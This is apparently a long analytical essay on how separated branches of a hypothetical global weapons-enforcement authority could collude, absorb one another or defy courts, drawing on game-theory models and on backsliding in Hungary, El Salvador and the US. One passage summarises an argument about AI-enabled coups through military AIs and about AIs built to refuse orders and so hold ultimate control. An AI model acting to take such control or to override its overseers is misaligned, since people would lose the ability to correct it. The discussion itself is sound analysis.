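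Weingast's game is most troubling here because its good equilibrium exists only if resistance works when both groups join. Suppose joint resistance succeeds with probability s. B will then resist only if q × s is at least 1/2, where q is the chance that A joins, and A will resist only if the chance that B joins, multiplied by s, is at least 1/3. Even if each group is 90% sure the other will join, a 40% chance of success gives a product of only 0.36. That is enough for A but not for B, so B will give in, and A will too once it realises this. If resistance cannot succeed at all, giving in is the only equilibrium, however clearly the charter defines its limits.

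Outsiders might still have some leverage if the enforcer depends on them for money, spare parts, or citizens to work as inspectors and technicians. States that jointly withheld these could make a seizure of power fail without fighting, in which case s would be well above zero. The authority's founders could try to preserve this dependence, for instance by having key components made in several countries and limiting how much the service may stockpile. But a few states could use the same leverage to protect a weapons programme of their own.

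Otherwise the resisting groups have to be inside the enforcer. The assembly and the court could take the places of A and B, with a clear rule for when to act, such as a fixed date on which the service must leave a seized plant unless they renew the order. But if the service stays after that date, the assembly and the court can make it leave only if some of the people who operate the force obey them instead. Those people face the same choice as Weingast's citizens, since an officer who refuses alone may lose his career or liberty, though the operation may stop if a thousand refuse together.

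## How separate branches come to act as one

Officials can act together to get around a constitution, just as officers may save one by refusing an unlawful order together. The assembly, the service and the court of the example authority might all answer to the same outside party. One of them might pay another to keep quiet, or their leaders might agree to seize power and share it. In each case the charter's vetoes would fail because nobody would use them.

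### One party in every branch

Levinson had doubted that officials would defend their own branch. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), he and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argued instead that the central contest in American government is between parties, rather than between the executive, the legislature and the courts. Congress therefore checks a president much less when his own party controls it than when the other party does. Pildes repeated the thesis in a 2007 lecture, reported in The Law School Magazine's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

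Several famous investigations and impeachments fit the thesis that the separation of powers depends on divided government. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists the Watergate inquiry, the Church Committee's 1975 investigation of domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings. In all three, a Democratic Congress investigated a Republican administration. A Republican Congress impeached two Democratic presidents, Andrew Johnson in 1868 and Bill Clinton in 1998. A Democratic House impeached Donald Trump, a Republican, in 2019 and 2021.

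Such a list is weaker evidence than it looks. Between 1969 and 2001, the party opposing the president controlled at least one house of Congress for 26 of the 32 years. If the three investigations had happened at random times in that period, the chance that all three fell under divided government would have been more than half.

Comparing what Congress does under unified and divided government is a better test, and the results are mixed. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied major laws passed after the Second World War and found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. But David Mayhew, in *Divided We Govern* (1991), found that Congress held well-publicised investigations of the executive about as often under unified government as under divided government.

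Critics also disagree about why party matters. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) argues that when members of Congress resist only presidents of the other party, it is a sign that the separation of powers has broken down, since in a working system they would protect Congress whoever was president. On that view, the remedy would be to elect people committed to Congress as an institution, as the columnist David Broder urged (quoted in Balkinization, 2006). Patricia Wald (2007), a retired federal judge, blamed the way Congress works. She thought its workings had deteriorated over decades until members could no longer unite against an overbearing executive, even when they wanted to.

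Gregory Elinson goes further and denies that divided government has ever produced a sustained defence of Congress's powers. He examined the impeachments of Clinton and Trump and several attempts at major reform, and concluded that disagreement within parties matters a great deal. If he is right, a president has more to fear from divisions within his own party than the simple contrast between unified and divided government suggests.

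In the example authority, the closest equivalent to a party would be a bloc of governments that vote together. Founders who accept even part of Levinson and Pildes's argument should ask which bloc is likely to control each branch, and how firmly. The answer depends partly on voting rules. Stephen Gardbaum, whose article Election Law Blog summarises, extends the argument to all forms of government and adds that the method of voting shapes the party system. If a bare majority of governments fills every seat in the assembly and also elects the judges, one bloc can take both branches, whereas proportional voting would give its opponents seats in each.

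Levinson and Pildes also considered giving the opposition some powers, so that a check survives when one party wins every branch. In the example authority, any third of the assembly's delegates might have the right to open an inquiry and read the service's files. The losing bloc would then have the motive and the means to expose an abuse, though it could also use inquiries to harass the service during a dangerous operation.

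Keeping the branches in rival hands also has a drawback. Pildes's later article, *The Decline of American Government*, is about the government's limited capacity to function and describes a widespread worry that highly disciplined parties fit badly into a system of separated powers. Rival blocs in the assembly and the court might stop a needed order just to embarrass each other.

### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

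Officials who don't belong to the same party can still make a deal with each other. The economist Jean Tirole modelled the simplest case in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner hires a worker and a supervisor to watch the worker. The worker knows whether conditions make his job easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes gets proof of which it is. If the owner never learns that the job is easy, the worker can put in little effort and blame the results on hard conditions, so he will share some of his gain with a supervisor who hides the proof.

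The owner can prevent the worker from bribing the supervisor by paying the supervisor at least as much for proof as the worker would pay to suppress it. Tirole showed that, in his model, no contract is better for the owner than one that rules out bribes. But the reward is expensive, so a supervisor who might take bribes is worth less to the owner than an honest one. The model assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it.

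Suppose a factory owner runs a forbidden production line. He earns 10 million dollars from it if no evidence reaches the court, 4 million if one piece of evidence does, and nothing if two pieces do. An inspector who has found both pieces can demand up to 10 million for hiding them, so the authority must offer the inspector at least that much to report them. If the inspector has found only one piece, hiding it is worth 6 million to the owner, so the reward must be at least 6 million.

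*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed how dividing work among several self-interested regulators can make it cheaper to prevent such deals. Suppose two inspectors can each find only one of the pieces of evidence, and neither knows what the other has found. Hiding the first piece is worth 6 million to the owner if the second inspector has found nothing, but only 4 million if the second has already reported his evidence. An inspector who wants to be sure the owner will accept must therefore ask for no more than 4 million, so a slightly larger reward is enough to get him to report what he found. The authority then pays about 8 million instead of 10 million when both pieces are found, and about 4 million instead of 6 million when only one is.

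The saving depends on that caution. Laffont and Martimort's result holds for various preferences and timings, but only if the regulators make "safe" offers, which the other side accepts whatever its circumstances. A bolder inspector could ask for 6 million and report his evidence if the owner refused. The authority would then have to offer each inspector 6 million, or 12 million in all, which is more than it paid a single inspector. If the two inspectors shared what they knew, they could jointly demand 10 million, just as one inspector could.

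Dividing a regulator can also make its decisions worse. In Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), a firm facing two regulators profits less from information that only it has, but allocation is less efficient than under one regulator. If two of the authority's inspectorates each restricted a vaccine plant, the plant might cheat less but also make fewer vaccines.

The owner can also pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this to Tirole's model and found that the employer can ignore the problem if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. As a rough example, suppose a search takes effort that the inspector values at 100,000 dollars and finds the 10-million-dollar secret half the time. The reward must then rise by 200,000 dollars to cover the effort behind each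 success. If only one search in a hundred finds the secret, the reward must rise by 10 million dollars, which doubles it. Good detection equipment therefore makes inspectors harder to bribe as well as better at finding weapons.

### Three keys to an army

Officials who control the force could take everything, while a bribe usually buys one decision. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made this argument in October 2026. He wrote that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight, and most of these people believe in democratic rule. If AI replaces both groups, whoever commands the military AIs no longer needs their consent.

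Alexander imagines a rule that the president, the speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve any order to military AIs. This would stop the president from carrying out a coup alone, but the three together could still set up an oligarchy and "divide the lightcone among themselves", the lightcone being everything their civilisation could ever reach.

Any approval rule has this weakness, because people who can jointly give every lawful order can also jointly give an unlawful one, unless the machines refuse it. Alexander shows that such a seizure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Because a committee of senior officers holds the third key, a plotter might need to win over more than three people. But he stresses that defenders have to succeed every time, while a plotter has to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful pact were 1% a year, the chance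 of at least one in a century would be about 63%.

He considers giving voters the keys, so that 51% of them must personally approve each order, but doubts that anyone will build such a system. It would also be too slow for an inspection force chasing a virus. He would prefer to build AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself, which would refuse to serve a coup, as many human soldiers would. He admits that this gives the AIs ultimate control. Their makers would also have to get the loyalty right, since the same flaw might appear in every copy.

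### Which partner would be next

Partners in a coup also have to fear each other. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this danger in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in its final version as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their game, each member has a fixed strength, and a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. Under majority rule, a group can expel everyone else if it has more than half the total strength of those still inside. Expelled members get nothing and never return, while those who remain receive shares in proportion to their strength. Members can't make binding promises, and they all consider what will happen later when they choose a move.

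Suppose three members have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, since even the weakest pair has 7 of the 12 units. But the stronger partner would then have more than half of the remaining strength and could expel the weaker one. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join, so no pair forms.

If three branches have strengths 4, 4 and 4, two of them can combine to expel the third, which raises each partner's share from a third to a half. Neither partner can then expel the other, because each has exactly half of the pair's strength. Equal branches can therefore find it easier to combine against a third.

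Under majority rule this happens only if the strengths are exactly equal. If they are 4, 4.1 and 4.2, the stronger partner in every pair again has more than half of the pair's combined strength, and the pact fails. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude exact ties when they prove that the game has a single outcome. For members of nearly equal strength, they find that only groups of certain sizes, such as one, three, seven or fifteen, can rule.

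Real fights may require more than a bare majority. Suppose a group needs more than 60% of the strength to expel the rest:

| Pair | Share of all strength | Stronger partner's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 58% | 57% |
| 3 and 5 | 67% | 63% |
| 4 and 5 | 75% | 56% |

The members with strengths 4 and 5 can now expel the third, and they are close enough in strength that neither can then expel the other, so unequal strengths no longer prevent a pact. Founders could spread the strengths further apart, for example to 4, 7 and 11, so that no pair would be both stable and strong enough to expel the third. But one branch would then have half of the total strength, which would make absorption easier.

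The game also does not protect anyone outside the group. In the paper's model, three members with strengths 3, 4 and 5 go on ruling together, because any two who expelled the third would soon turn on each other. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones. This strengthens Alexander's case against the three keys, since mutual distrust need not break up a pact of three.

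The need for all three keys could make such a pact last. If the machines still require all three approvals after the coup, no two conspirators can use them against the third, because the veto meant to protect the public now protects each of them. Requiring only two keys would not help, because two officials could then seize power without the third and would still need each other afterwards.

The game leaves out much of politics, including reputation, luck, public resistance and the chance that winners take over the losers' strength. Juntas do break up, and Egorov and Sonin (2026) list palace coups and the breakdown of a ruler's support coalition among the internal threats to a regime in their survey of dictatorships, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*. But a palace coup may only replace one ruler with another. The game also applies poorly to the example authority as it stands, because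 the service has all the physical strength and needs no partner to overpower the others.

### Making a pact harder to form

Founders can start by having each branch selected separately, as Madison advised. If a bloc has an even chance of winning each of three independent selections, it wins all three only one time in eight. If the same governments make all three choices on the same day, its chance of winning all three may be close to one in two. Selection by lot, which Venice mixed into its elections, can also make the outcome harder to arrange in advance. However, separate selection causes more deadlock, and officials chosen by lot may lack the skills for the job.

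Staggered terms slow a bloc that is trying to take over the court. Suppose the court has nine judges and replaces one every two years. A bloc that gains control of appointments wins a majority with its fifth judge, eight years after its first. Its opponents may recover in that time. But honest governments would need just as long to replace a corrupt majority. Each judge also serves eighteen years, long enough for colleagues to learn whom they can trust with a secret and to punish anyone who breaks a promise. Shorter terms would weaken those bonds but leave judges thinking about their next job.

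The prospect of a job in another branch can serve as a bribe. A judge who hopes to command the enforcement service may approve its orders for years without being paid to. A ban on moving between branches removes this temptation, and it should also cover jobs with contractors, since a branch could arrange the same reward through them. But the ban would also stop a small authority from promoting an experienced inspector to its court, and few outsiders understand weapons plants as well. A waiting period of several years would keep some of that expertise available, though it would leave a more distant reward in place.

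The charter could also reward the first partner to expose a pact. Suppose seized power is worth 300 units, shared equally among the partners, while exposing the pact is worth 30 and a failed pact is worth nothing. Each partner thinks every other partner has an independent 80% chance of staying silent. With three partners, staying silent is worth 100 × 0.8², or 64 units, so the pact holds. With five, it is worth 60 × 0.8⁴, or about 25, so exposing the pact is worth more. But requiring five branches to agree would also block many more needed actions.

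The reward for confessing has to grow with what the conspirators stand to gain. If control of the only force on Earth is worth 3,000 units instead of 300, a reward of 30 changes nothing, even with five partners. Tirole's remedy therefore works better against an inspector hiding one production line than against a general planning to take over the world. Immunity from punishment may persuade some conspirators whom money cannot, especially if each fears that another will confess first.

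Rewards also encourage false accusations, because evidence against an official is often easier to invent than in Tirole's model. An inspector might threaten an innocent plant owner with a fabricated report. Requiring independent proof before paying would reduce this danger, but it would also discourage a witness whose only evidence is a private conversation. The witness also needs to be able to tell someone outside the pact who can act before the partners use force.

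## How one branch absorbs the others

A branch that can take over the others one at a time needs no partners and may never have to use force. In elected governments this branch is usually the executive, and it can usually cite a vote or a law that permits each step.

### Small legal steps

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, called this process executive aggrandizement. Elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge them. Unlike a coup, the process is slow and leaves the same person in office. Each change comes through some kind of vote or a legal decree from a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate. Open seizures of power have become rarer. Five elected leaders suspended their constitutions in the 1990s, but Bermeo counts only one, in Niger, between 2000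 and 2013.

A typical leader wins office, fills the courts, changes the electoral rules, takes over the auditors and the media, and then extends his time in power. Filling the courts early makes sense because judges could strike down the later steps. But Bermeo sets out no fixed order, and Turkey's government under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan started with the press when it made journalists easier to prosecute in 2004. It turned to the courts in 2010, when a referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 constitutional judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister control over the board that disciplines judges, and more than 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

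Small steps are hard to resist. Bermeo points out that changes to district boundaries or voter registration seem too arcane to bring out crowds, and that when judges and journalists do protest, a government can dismiss them as special interests. In Weingast's game of two groups facing a ruler, letting a seizure stand reduced a group's payoff by 3, and resisting reduced it by 1. If the ruler takes the same 3 in six steps of 0.5, no single step is worth resisting. A group that looked ahead would resist the first step, but it would need help from the other group, which might see only a minor reform.

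*The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard 2021) draws on sixteen cases and lists three causes of backsliding: small steps, polarization, and the ruler's control of the legislature, which mattered most in Hungary.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in Hungary's April 2010 election. The electoral system favoured the largest party, so Fidesz got about 68% of the seats in the single-chamber parliament. Two thirds of the members can amend the constitution, a threshold that had been a safeguard only because no single party had reached it before.

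The Constitutional Court could still strike down ordinary laws. Fidesz changed the nomination rules so that it could choose new judges without the opposition's consent, and it enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. After the court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away the court's power to review most laws on taxes and the budget. Parliament made these changes by amending the constitution, and the court held that it could not judge the content of an amendment, so it did not block them.

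Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) describes how Fidesz lowered the retirement age for judges to 62 in 2011 to force out senior judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union found this unlawful in 2012, but by then many of them had left. In 2013 the government lifted the age limit so that five constitutional judges it favoured could stay.

The voters were the remaining check on Fidesz. A 2011 law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the districts, and in 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote. Fidesz had also chosen the members of the media council that supervised broadcasters. Hungary had no term limits for prime ministers, so Orbán did not need to extend his term.

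Orbán's advantages had made him hard to beat, but voters removed him in April 2026 after sixteen years in power. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a landslide and a two-thirds majority of its own, according to Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president*.

The new majority is using the same power to amend the constitution to undo Orbán's changes. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, including years already served, which bars Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) by the Polish research centre OSW. On 13 July parliament passed a further amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. It ends the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority elected in 2024, and restores a retirement age of 70 on the Constitutional Court. According to *V Maďarsku schválili dodatek k ústavě, cílí na konec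 prezidenta* on the Czech news site Lidovky.cz, four of the 15 judges must therefore leave, including the court's president, Péter Polt, and the court regains its power to review budget laws. The Fiscal Council loses its veto, and fewer laws will need a two-thirds majority. Magyar promised that work on a new constitution would begin in the autumn.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the government has a mandate to repair the damage but objects to its method. The public had five days to comment. The government could have sought to impeach Sulyok, but the Constitutional Court would have heard the case, and it chose to amend the constitution instead. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissal of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. András Baka lost his post as head of the Supreme Court under Orbán after criticising judicial reforms.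 Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării* reports that he considers Magyar's approach justified if it opens the way to a new constitutional order.

A gentler method might have achieved little in Hungary. Poland's coalition, which took office in 2023, cannot amend the constitution alone, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still rates Polish democracy below its 2015 level. But a majority that can amend the constitution in three weeks can restore checks and remove its opponents in the same vote. Unless Hungary's new constitution makes amendments harder to pass, its courts will depend on the restraint of whichever party next wins two thirds of the seats.

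### El Salvador from 2021

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019 without a majority in the assembly. In February 2020 he entered the chamber with armed soldiers to press deputies to approve a security loan, but left without their approval. A year later his party won control of the assembly, so he no longer needed soldiers to pressure deputies. The table lists the main steps since then, based on Semana's *¿Bukele para siempre?* (2026), beside the checks that should have stopped them.

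| Date | Change | Check in place | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The assembly removes the constitutional judges and the attorney general | The judges could declare their removal void | They did, but the police helped install their replacements |
| September 2021 | The new judges allow a president to serve two terms in a row | The constitution forbade it | The judges who interpreted it owed their posts to Bukele's majority |
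| November 2023 | Bukele takes leave from office in order to run again | The electoral tribunal could refuse to register him | It followed the judges' ruling |
| January 2025 | The assembly allows a single legislature to pass and ratify amendments | Two successive legislatures had to agree, with an election between them | Bukele's party controlled both |
| July 2025 | The assembly abolishes limits on re-election | Three quarters of the deputies had to agree | Bukele's bloc held 57 of the 60 seats |

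The bloc passed and ratified the last change in a single day, as Radio Universidad de Chile's *Bukele consigue luz verde para su reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2025) reports. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished the second round of voting. Bukele's current term will end early so that he can run in February 2027. His party nominated him in July 2026.

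The first step was decisive because no independent constitutional court reviewed any change after May 2021, although each still received the approvals the law required. A count of El Salvador's formal vetoes would have shown little difference between 2019 and 2024.

La Opinión's *Pese a críticas, Nayib Bukele defiende reelección indefinida en El Salvador* (2026) quotes Bukele defending the result to critics. He wrote that voters had freely given his party its majority, and that Canada, Britain and Germany also allow indefinite re-election. Voters did re-elect him in 2024 with 85% of the vote, after a crackdown under emergency powers had reduced gang violence to historic lows. But parliaments in those three countries can dismiss the head of government between elections, while El Salvador's president serves a fixed term. In Hungary, though, parliament's power to dismiss Orbán meant little while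 his own party held the majority.

### How far constraints have weakened

Nord and colleagues' report comes from V-Dem, a research project based in Gothenburg that rates democracy around the world. V-Dem usually asks five or more experts to independently rate each feature of a country's politics, then combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its index of legislative constraints reflects, among other things, whether the legislature questions and investigates the executive. Its index of judicial constraints reflects whether the government obeys the courts and whether the highest courts are independent.

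In the United States, the legislative index fell about 29% in 2025, from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in over a century. This was the largest one-year drop in American history. The judicial index fell from 0.90 to 0.84. No constitutional amendment took powers away from Congress that year. Republicans controlled both houses and, according to Nord and colleagues, they let President Trump cancel or redirect money that Congress had approved. Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. This fits Levinson and Pildes's argument that Congress does little to restrain a president from its majority party.

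V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, so it can't produce figures for 2026 until the year ends. Those figures will include new ratings of the November congressional elections, whereas the 2025 figures reuse the ratings from 2024. An episode from early 2026 already suggests how a president can work around a court that does act. After the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs, Trump imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law.

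The experts' ratings are estimates. V-Dem puts the American score for liberal democracy at 0.57 for 2025, down from 0.75, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) examined evidence that requires less judgement than these ratings do, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. Experts may have become gloomier, or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that such evidence misses.

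V-Dem researchers, including the project's founding director Staffan Lindberg, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that they had tested for growing pessimism among experts and found none. They added that data that seem objective also depend on hidden judgements. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* found that experts on American democracy who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than those who had not. This suggests that V-Dem did not choose unusually pessimistic experts, but the comparison would not reveal pessimism shared by both groups.

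The dispute concerns the world as a whole more than any one country. Little and Meng said in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that they were not arguing that V-Dem had misjudged particular cases. El Salvador's assembly dismissed its constitutional judges, a fact that can be established without expert ratings. But the exact size of the American decline is a matter of judgement.

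### Why voters allow it

Voters may have a reason to want fewer checks in countries where the rich can buy influence. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) argues that checks keep a president from enriching himself, but also make him cheaper to bribe because he gains less from office. Poorer voters may therefore accept some theft in return for redistribution that the elite cannot afford to block with bribes.

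Suppose, as a simplified example, that a president's satisfaction from money is the square root of the amount in millions, and that cancelling a programme for the poor would lower his satisfaction by one unit. Without checks, he takes 16 million from the treasury, which gives him 4 units. To get him to cancel the programme, the elite must bribe him with 9 million, which brings his total to 25 million and gives him 5 units. With checks, he takes nothing from the treasury, and a bribe of 1 million is enough.

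Suppose the programme is worth 20 million to the poor majority, and the elite can raise only 5 million, which is enough to bribe the president only when there are checks. Without checks, the majority gets the programme but loses 16 million to theft, for a net gain of 4 million. With checks, it loses nothing to theft but doesn't get the programme, so it gains nothing. If the elite could not organise a bribe at all, the majority would gain the full 20 million with checks and would want to keep them.

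This agrees with the economists' finding that checks are less likely where the elite is well organised and where high inequality makes redistribution more valuable. Their case studies are Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela. The theory explains El Salvador less well, because Bukele seems to be popular more for making people safer from gangs than for redistribution.

Other voters value checks but care more about party and policy. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates, whose parties and policies varied at random. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as wanting a governor to ignore rulings by judges from the other party. Others had a neutral item instead, such as service on a committee that schedules the legislature's sessions. As Graham explained to the Niskanen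 Center, the researchers had recorded respondents' policy views one to three weeks earlier, so they could measure how much policy disagreement a voter would accept to avoid an undemocratic candidate.

In a survey, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share on average. When candidates combined party and policy as they usually do in real elections, the loss fell to 3.5%, which could decide a close race but would not threaten a safe seat. Respondents were told plainly what each candidate stood for. Governments that weaken checks usually call it reform, so the real loss may be smaller.

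Graham and Svolik used Montana's 2017 special election to Congress as a test outside the survey. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, physically attacked a journalist on the eve of the vote and still won. Because many people had already voted by post, the researchers could compare votes cast before and after the attack.

If voters punish so little, something else must explain why some democracies survive. *Democracy in Trouble* compares countries where elected leaders dismantled democracy with similar countries where they failed. The leaders who failed had lost their positions through serious mistakes, including major policy blunders, and the founders of a global enforcer can hardly plan on such mistakes.

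### Why it is usually the executive

The executive has several advantages in a contest over power, although Madison expected the legislature to be the most dangerous branch. The executive has one head, who can decide alone, while a legislature has to assemble a majority. It can act first and leave the others to respond, as Hungary's government did when it retired judges before the European court could rule. Its officials hold most of the information needed to challenge it. It also commands the police and the army, and in May 2021 El Salvador's police sided against the country's judges despite a ruling in the judges' favour.

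Courts and legislatures can also overreach. Nord and colleagues describe how Thailand's Constitutional Court dissolved the election-winning Move Forward Party in August 2024 and banned its leaders from politics for ten years. The court removed one prime minister that year and another in 2025. In Ecuador, Congress removed President Abdalá Bucaram in 1997 by declaring him mentally unfit, which took only a simple majority, while impeachment required two thirds.

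Overreach by one branch can also provoke overreach by another. Bermeo notes that the three elected presidents before Rafael Correa in Ecuador all lost office early, partly because of decisions by legislators and jurists. Correa took office in 2007 and persuaded a new constitutional assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its work. Bermeo sees such moves as partly defensive.

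A court or legislature that removes a leader still needs someone to run the ministries and command the troops, so another executive usually takes office. England's Parliament governed without a king from 1649, but in 1653 Oliver Cromwell, the commander of its army, expelled its members.

In the example authority, most of these advantages would be stronger for the service. Because the service would hold all the force, the assembly could not turn to a rival army. Only the service's inspectors would have been inside the suspected plants, so the judges would see only the evidence that the inspectors brought back. The service could also act faster in an emergency than the assembly, which might have delegates from more than a hundred states who would find it hard to agree on a response. A director who had prevented one epidemic would find it easier to ask for wider powers.

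Unlike Orbán and Bukele, the director would not have the advantage of having been elected by the public. But member governments could behave much like Graham and Svolik's voters and tolerate a breach of the charter by a director whose decisions suited them. Small states that expected powerful ones to buy the judges might also prefer a service that no court could stop, for the same reason as the poor majority in the bribery example.

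A single enforcer's opponents would also lack foreign allies. Bermeo observes that opponents who mobilise against a stolen election often depend on such allies. Hungary escaped through an election its government could lose, and officials then obeyed the winner. The closest equivalent in the example authority would be a fixed date on which the director's command ends unless a newly chosen assembly renews it. Like the date for leaving a seized plant, it would work only if the officers who operate the force respected it.

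## Whether a court can bind the body that holds the force

Officers deciding whether a commander has outstayed his legal term usually rely on a court to tell them what the law requires. In *The Federalist* No. 78 (1788), Alexander Hamilton explained why a court can do little more than that. The executive commands the armed forces and the legislature controls the money, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and needs the executive's help to carry out its rulings. Hamilton thought this made the judiciary the least dangerous branch. He wanted judges to keep their posts during good behaviour so that the other branches could not intimidate them, but others may still disobey the orders of a judge with secure tenure.

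*Judicial Power in Domestic and International Politics* (Staton and Moore 2011) calls a court powerful only if its judges decide freely and the government obeys rulings it dislikes. A state can force its citizens to keep their contracts, but nobody stands above the state to make it keep its own promises. The paper therefore rejects the common view that national courts have enforcement behind them and international courts do not. A single global enforcer's court would likewise have no higher body to make the enforcer obey its rulings.

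### Why armed officials obey judges

Some officers obey a court because they believe they should, and others because they fear prosecution later. A ruling also helps them act together. In Weingast's game-theoretic model, people resist a ruler only if they expect others to join them, and when a rule is vague they can't be sure others will. A court can settle such a case by publishing a judgment, from which every officer learns on the same day that an order is unlawful and that the other officers know it too.

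Governments may also obey courts because the public would punish them for refusing, or because courts are useful to them. Staton and Moore list several such uses identified by other scholars. A ruler who lets judges protect property can borrow and attract investment more easily. A party that expects to lose power may want strong judges to protect it afterwards. Judges can also reveal which policies are failing.

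Most of these reasons would be weaker in a single enforcer. A service that needs no investors gains little from reassuring them, and a director who expects to stay for good needs no protection from a successor. Judges would also have less reason to rule against a director whose position looks secure. Gretchen Helmke, whose book Staton and Moore review, argues that Argentina's judges began ruling against governments that looked likely to fall, hoping to keep their posts under the next one. Courts' value as a source of information would weaken least, since a director may still want to know when inspectors are lying to him.

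A ruler may also want a court that binds everyone else. Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* describes how Russia's regional governments routinely ignored the Constitutional Court. In late 2001 Vladimir Putin pushed through a law that set strict deadlines for obeying the court's rulings, but its penalties applied only to regional governments, not federal bodies.

### When defiance pays

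Vanberg's theory concerns a court that can annul a government's acts but has to leave the remedy to the government. In a simplified version, the director of the example authority's service gains 20 units by keeping a seized plant after the judges have told him to return it. If the public notices, he loses 50 units in support and money. He gains on average by defying the judges if the chance that the public notices is below 40%, because 0.4 × 50 = 20.

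The judges can foresee that the director might ignore their ruling. Suppose an obeyed ruling is worth 1 unit to them, an ignored one is worth -3 because they lose standing, and approving the seizure is worth 0. They will rule against the director only if they think the chance of obedience is at least three quarters. So a court that nobody ever defies may be strong, or its judges may have learned to avoid the cases in which they would be defied.

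Public support protects a court only if people can see when its rulings are defied. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", a type of clause that let Congress cancel agencies' decisions without passing a law. Few voters follow such clauses, and Vanberg reports that although Congress removed them from some statutes, it put them into more than 200 new ones over the next decade.

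Publicity does not help a court whose ruling the public hates. In August 1995, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a Bavarian requirement to display a crucifix in every public elementary classroom. More than 700,000 people signed a petition against the verdict. In December, the state parliament passed a new rule that still required the crosses but told school principals to seek a compromise with parents who objected. One of the court's judges joked that there were now more crucifixes than before. In a formal model from *Scrutiny Weakens Courts?*, public awareness can give a government an electoral reason to ignore an unpopular court. In the example above, if the public approved of the director's defiance, so that exposure gained him 10 units instead of losing him 50, he would defy the judges at any level of publicity.

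In Clifford Carrubba's model, governments enforce rules by punishing each other, so enforcement doesn't depend on voters. *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law* (Carrubba and Gabel 2013) presents a version in which several governments have agreed on rules that each wants the others to keep. The burden of complying changes from year to year, and only the government that bears it knows how heavy it is. The members want to excuse a government in real difficulty but punish one that is cheating. A court helps them tell the difference. A complaint alerts them to a possible violation, and the arguments and briefs that follow show the other members how much is at stake and which side each of them supports.

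Under this model, the members want a government to comply only if the total gains exceed the total losses. Suppose that when a state complies, four others gain 3 units each, two others lose 1 unit each, and the state itself loses 8. The total is 12 − 2 − 8 = 2, so the group gains from compliance and has a reason to back the court. If the state would lose 11 instead, the total falls to −1, so the others would rather excuse it and it can safely ignore an adverse ruling. The court can therefore help governments keep the bargain they wanted, but cannot make them go beyond it.

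In 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community ruled against Zimbabwe's seizure of white-owned farms. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and in 2010 the member governments suspended the tribunal instead of punishing Zimbabwe.

High compliance rates can hide this weakness. Carrubba and Gabel imagine a government that breaks its obligations 90 times in 100 and would obey an adverse ruling in only five of those cases. Potential plaintiffs foresee most of the cases in which the government would disobey, so they bring only ten, including the five in which it would obey. The judges foresee disobedience in four of the other five and rule for the government in those four. The government therefore loses six cases and obeys five of the rulings, a compliance rate of 83%, although the court has corrected only five of the 90 violations.

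Carrubba's model fits the member states of the example authority better than it fits the service. A state that ignored the court would risk losing the other states' cooperation, and the service could also compel it to obey. The service does not exchange cooperation with anyone, so it would not face that risk. The authority might therefore have a court that the service can ignore even though every government on Earth obeys it, much like the Russian court after 2001.

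### American presidents and court orders

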